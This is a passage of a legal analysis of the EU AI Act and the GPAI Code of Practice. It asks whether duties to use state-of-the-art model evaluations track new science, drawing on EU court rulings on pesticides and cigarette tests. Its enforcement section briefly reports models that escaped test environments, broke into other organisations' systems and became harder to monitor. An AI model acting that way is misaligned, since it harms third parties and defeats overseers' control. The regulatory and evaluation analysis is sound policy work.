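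Elicitation methods already varied when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared those reported for eight developers' models with this requirement. The methods included flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and five attempts per task in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

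The Code deals less directly with tests on which models already get the top score. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and such tests are of little use for measuring a higher level. But the Code also exempts any model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one from some requirements, including outside evaluation. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Two models that both score 100% would meet that condition however much they differ.

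As further safeguards, the benchmarks must be state of the art, which a saturated one arguably is not, and the company must know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. But the earlier model may have had little scrutiny. If it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, it can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

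The rules on repeating evaluations are more demanding. A company must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as stages of training. It must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The Code's examples include serious incidents, new tools for the model, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A better test can therefore trigger a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed. The company must finish within a "reasonable" time, and may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

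For its most capable models, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies for the shortcut. Because of the first exemption, the six-month deadline does not require companies to run newer tests on an unchanged model. Only the "reasonable grounds" rule does, and the company is the first to judge whether that rule applies. Each company must also review its overall safety framework at least every 12 months and keep it state of the art.

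The chapter has no timetable for updating its text. Article 56(8) of the AI Act has the AI Office encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards, but sets no deadline. The drafters wanted the AI Office to continuously supplement the Code with guidance on new developments.

So far the 2025 text seems to be developing mainly through interpretation. On 17 July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed how to apply specific measures, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In October 2026 the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for risk and adds a checklist. Such guidance can matter because signatories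 agreed to read the chapter in light of its purpose and the AI Office's guidance on the Act.

### High-risk systems and harmonised standards

The rules for high-risk systems set a slower-moving standard than the Code, which refers to the forefront of research. Article 8 requires these systems to meet the Act's requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, so a new test would probably count only once the field had accepted it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness, but does not require anyone to replace those benchmarks when they become outdated.

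Article 40 lets providers show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, AI systems and general-purpose models that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The presumption does not expire when the standard becomes outdated. The standards bodies have to revise the standard, or the Commission has to withdraw or restrict its reference, which it can do after an objection from a member state or the European Parliament.

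CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the standards, were still writing them when the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and their lateness was one reason the high-risk rules were delayed. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, a year later than planned. In the meantime, providers of general-purpose models were still relying on the Code. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expected them to have signed it or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

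### Which parts update themselves

| Part of the system | Does it move with the science? | What it takes to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations (Article 55) | Yes | Nothing |
| Code's duty to reassess when methods improve | Yes | The company must have reasonable grounds |
| State of the art for high-risk systems (Article 8) | Yes, once generally acknowledged | Nothing, but the duty is delayed |
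| Computing threshold (Article 51) | No | A delegated act |
| Designation criteria (Annex XIII) | No | A delegated act |
| Text of the Code | No | A review, with no set date |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | No | A revision, or a Commission decision on the reference |

The duties mostly update automatically, but the fixed parts of the law determine which models those duties cover and what counts as proof of compliance. An old threshold can leave a dangerous model outside the strictest rules unless the Commission designates it. A provider that follows an old harmonised standard could also be presumed compliant while using a test that experts no longer trust.

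The fixed text of the Code is less of a problem, because most of its evaluation requirements refer to the state of the art at the time. Its examples of good methods will still go out of date, and so will its list of four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation). Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a new danger would not automatically go unassessed.

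### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate its models, demand specific measures and ultimately fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover. In September a Commission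 spokesperson said the Commission could also restrict or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By late November, it had asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself.

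As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had taken no formal action beyond requesting information. It was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research. The planned investigations concern the break-ins and possible risk assessment failures, so they may not settle whether a company breaches Article 55 by relying on an outdated test.

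## Would the Court's reasoning apply to AI evaluation?

No court, regulator or scholar appears to have applied the Closer judgment to AI law, so any link between the two is an argument by analogy. The nearest published work, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), cites other EU case law on the precautionary principle and argues that the principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could cause irreversible damage. This supports regulating AI under uncertainty but leaves open which tests a company or regulator has to use.

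### The premises of the argument

The Court's reasoning in Closer relied on six features of pesticide law, and AI law shares only some of them.

| Pesticide law | AI law | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products must meet safety requirements in the light of current scientific and technical knowledge | Evaluations of the most capable models must reflect the state of the art (Article 55) | Yes, largely |
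| Guidance documents do not bind assessors | The Code of Practice is voluntary, but harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance | Partly |
| The regulation expressly rests on the precautionary principle | The Code's recitals mention the principle, but no article of the AI Act does | Partly |
| An authority must authorise each product before anyone sells it | Providers release general-purpose models on their own assessment | No |
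| Countries may review an authorisation at any time and must withdraw it if they find harm | The Commission may evaluate a model and restrict it, but does not have to | Partly |
| Third parties can challenge an authorisation in court | Outsiders can submit evidence, but there is no authorisation to challenge | No |

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act is the closest match to the pesticide standard, but it covers something different. The pesticide standard requires the product itself to be safe according to current knowledge, while Article 55(1)(a) applies to the protocols and tools used in the evaluation. A separate clause requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Evidence from outside the company matters even more for AI, because an AI provider assesses its own model, whereas a public authority assesses a pesticide.

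The Court of Justice gave the precautionary principle more weight than Corteva's argument about legal certainty. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) call precaution a binding principle of EU administrative law in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, and point out that the Code's recitals refer to it. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. A court could therefore use the principle in an AI case. But an AI company would have a better reply than Corteva had, because the Court confined its weighing of the two principles to "the specific field" of pesticide authorisations.

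The Court's most persuasive argument was that a country should not have to grant an authorisation it would immediately have to withdraw. That argument does not apply to general-purpose models, which need no prior authorisation, or to most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which their providers assess themselves. A weaker version does apply. Signatories to the Code agree to redo their assessment when evaluation methods materially improve, so it would be odd to let a company release a model based on a test it would have to replace the next day. However, this version relies on a voluntary code, whereas the Court could rely on two articles of the same regulation.

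The biggest practical difference is who can go to court. PAN Europe could sue over the Ctgb's decision. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. Campaign groups and independent researchers have no such right for these models. They can send evidence to the Office or the scientific panel, but cannot force either to make a decision. The first ruling on what "state of the art" means is therefore more likely to come in a case brought by a provider contesting a fine or an order than in one brought by someone who thinks the provider's tests are too old.

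### When an outdated method still binds

In Closer, the guidance documents were not binding. The Court has reached the opposite result where lawmakers wrote the test into the law.

A 2014 EU directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by named standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The ISO method leaves the tiny holes in the filter open, but smokers partly cover them. When the Dutch public health institute RIVM covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the permitted tar, according to DutchNews' *Anti-tobacco campaigners welcome EU court ruling on tar checks* (2022). A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to enforce the limits on cigarettes as people actually smoke them, using a stricter method called Canadian Intense.

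In the first of its two rulings on the case, Case C-160/20 (2022), the Court held that the directive refers to the ISO standards in mandatory terms and mentions no other method. According to the press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court also refused to judge the directive's validity by studies that appeared after its adoption. But the foundation could still challenge the method, because the EU had never published the standards in its Official Journal. They therefore bound manufacturers, which had access to them, but not the general public. For anyone they did not bind, the method had to be appropriate in light of scientific and technical developments. A court in Rotterdam relied on this reasoning to reject the ISO method.

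The authorities appealed to the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, which had also referred the Closer case, and it sent further questions to the EU Court. On 21 April 2026 the Court ruled that the foundation could not rely on another method. Its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), explains that the public must have free access to such standards, but the foundation had in fact had access to them. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, published by the campaigners, says the Dutch authorities agree in principle that the prescribed method is inadequate, but they still have to use it. The French National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) concludes that only the EU institutions, in particular the Commission, can update the method.

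The pesticide and cigarette judgments are compatible because pesticide lawmakers prescribed a level of knowledge and left the method open, while tobacco lawmakers prescribed the method. Article 55 of the AI Act is closer to the pesticide rule. The computing threshold in Article 51 is closer to the tobacco rule, because nobody could persuade a court to lower it from 10^25 by showing that smaller models have become just as capable. The threshold is less rigid than the cigarette test, though, because the Act requires the Commission to keep it up to date. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces Article 51(3), which gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change.

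Harmonised standards fall between the two. The Court explained their legal effect in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), Case C-613/14. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over rock aggregate, and a harmonised standard set out how to measure the aggregate's sulphur content. The Court held that such a standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. Under the construction directive, countries could not add requirements for products that met the standard. Companies could prove compliance by other means, but this did not reduce the standard's legal effects.

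However, the prescribed sulphur test did not bind the Irish court, because the directive governed market access and the dispute was about a private contract. By the same logic, a customer suing an AI provider for breach of contract could probably rely on a newer test even if the provider had followed a harmonised standard.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (Case C-588/21 P), the Court held in March 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. Outsiders can therefore read and criticise a test, but the cigarette case shows that access does not entitle them to replace it. A complaint to the European Ombudsman relies on *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* to argue that the Commission is developing the AI Act's standards without enough transparency. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*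 instead questions what the standards can certify, arguing that violations of fundamental rights depend too much on context for a technical standard to rule them out.

If an AI provider used an old test, the presumption would make it hard for the Commission to find a breach of any requirement that the standard covers. It would probably not prevent the Commission from acting on the danger itself. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask for mitigation measures if its own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, whether or not the provider has breached the Act. Article 82 gives national authorities a comparable power over high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

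The Commission can also reduce the problem in advance, because it reviews the content of each AI standard before giving it the presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It could reject a standard that names particular benchmarks and accept one that describes what a benchmark has to achieve. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* says lawmakers expect the standards to be updated when the state of the art changes, and a standard that doesn't name particular benchmarks would need updating less often.

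### A worked example

Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases a model in January. The company relied on a written test of laboratory knowledge, and the model scored below the level the company had defined as dangerous. The AI Office did not object to the test. In June, independent researchers publish a study in which novices working in a laboratory with the model's help complete steps that the written test did not cover.

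If the reasoning in Closer carries over, the provider cannot defend itself by saying that the test was acceptable under the Code. Like a guidance document, the Code would not limit the evidence that the provider must consider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the Code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". Under the Code's own text, the June study may also give the provider reasonable grounds to redo its assessment.

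The provider may still reject the study, for instance because it had few participants or no comparison group. But it should give its reasons, as the Dutch court required of the Ctgb in the Dagonis case. Mougan and colleagues propose criteria that would help here, namely that an evaluation should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk in question, and rigorous. The June study is more realistic than the written test but could be less rigorous.

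If the provider ignores the study, the researchers can take it to the AI Office, which may run its own evaluation using their method and ask for safeguards. If the Office ignores it too, the researchers have few options left.

The provider's strongest argument concerns punishment. Under the Closer judgment, a company can lose an authorisation because the science has changed, but the judgment does not establish that a company can be fined for having relied on the older science. If the written test was state of the art in January, the provider complied with Article 55 then, and a breach could begin only after it had had reasonable time to respond to the June study. A duty to use current methods is much easier to defend if it applies to future decisions without making past ones offences.

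The result would be different if the written test came from a harmonised standard with a published reference. The AI Office could still evaluate the model and ask for safeguards, but it would struggle to establish a breach of Article 55 until the Commission withdrew or restricted the reference.

### Real evidence on biology

The real evidence is harder to rank than the invented June study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Seven months later, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated a newer model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns non-novel weapons.

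The trial is older, but it has the stronger design. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the AI, and the participants did laboratory work instead of answering questions. Anthropic's decision was a company's judgement about its own model. A regulator that always preferred the newest evidence would wrongly discard the trial, which is still good evidence about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025.

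The trial also does not clear Opus 5.5, because it tested earlier models and a non-significant result with 153 people does not rule out a modest effect. The two findings do not contradict each other, since they concern different models.

Pesticide regulators have an easier task in this respect. Sulfoxaflor was the same molecule in 2019 as in 2015, so a good study of it stayed relevant. AI developers replace their models within months, so by the time a laboratory trial is published, few people may still use the models it tested. "Most reliable" therefore has to mean most reliable about the model under assessment. For a new model, that will sometimes require acting on weaker evidence until someone runs a better study.

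### Objections to an open-ended duty

Developers could reasonably complain that they cannot plan for tests that do not exist yet. The Court told Corteva that applicants can expect knowledge to change, and this applies at least as well to AI companies, whose own work makes the tests obsolete. But an AI company faces fines as well as the loss of a product. The AI Office could address most of this concern by announcing when it considers a new method state of the art and giving providers time to adopt it, unless the new evidence points to a serious danger.

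Changing the tests also makes it harder to compare models over time. This is a good reason to keep running an old benchmark alongside a new one, which usually costs little, but not to accept the old score as evidence of safety.

A more serious objection is that evaluation science is immature, so a new test may be worse than the one it replaces. Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no established method for deciding whether two evaluations are equally effective, and that the choice partly depends on value judgements. This is a reason not to make providers adopt every new test, but a much weaker reason not to make them consider new evidence and explain why it was or was not persuasive.

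EU measures must also be proportionate, and Mougan and colleagues take this to mean that a regulator should not require an evaluation if a less burdensome one is equally effective. They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which code segments contain the planted flaws, so failure is reassuring, but success is weak evidence that the model could carry out a real attack. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if the model does well or there are other signs of danger.

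Proportionality also counts against old tests, because it is difficult to justify making a company run a saturated one.

Mattioli's worry about diverging regulators applies less to general-purpose models than to pesticides, because only the Commission supervises those models. It applies more to high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise. One country could accept an old fairness test for a hiring tool while its neighbour demanded a newer one.

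The best response to these objections is probably to require every provider to run the same small set of tests, kept unchanged for a year or so, and also to consider reliable newer evidence, including evidence from outsiders. Providers would have to tell the AI Office why they had set any of that evidence aside. They would know part of what to expect and scores would remain comparable, but passing the tests would never be enough to prove that a model is safe.

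The minimum set of tests would still become outdated, as the bee guidance did, so each test should expire on a set date unless the AI Office renews it. An outdated test would then lapse if there were no agreement to renew it, whereas in the pesticide system disagreement kept one in place. Until a test expires, the duty to consider better evidence would still apply.
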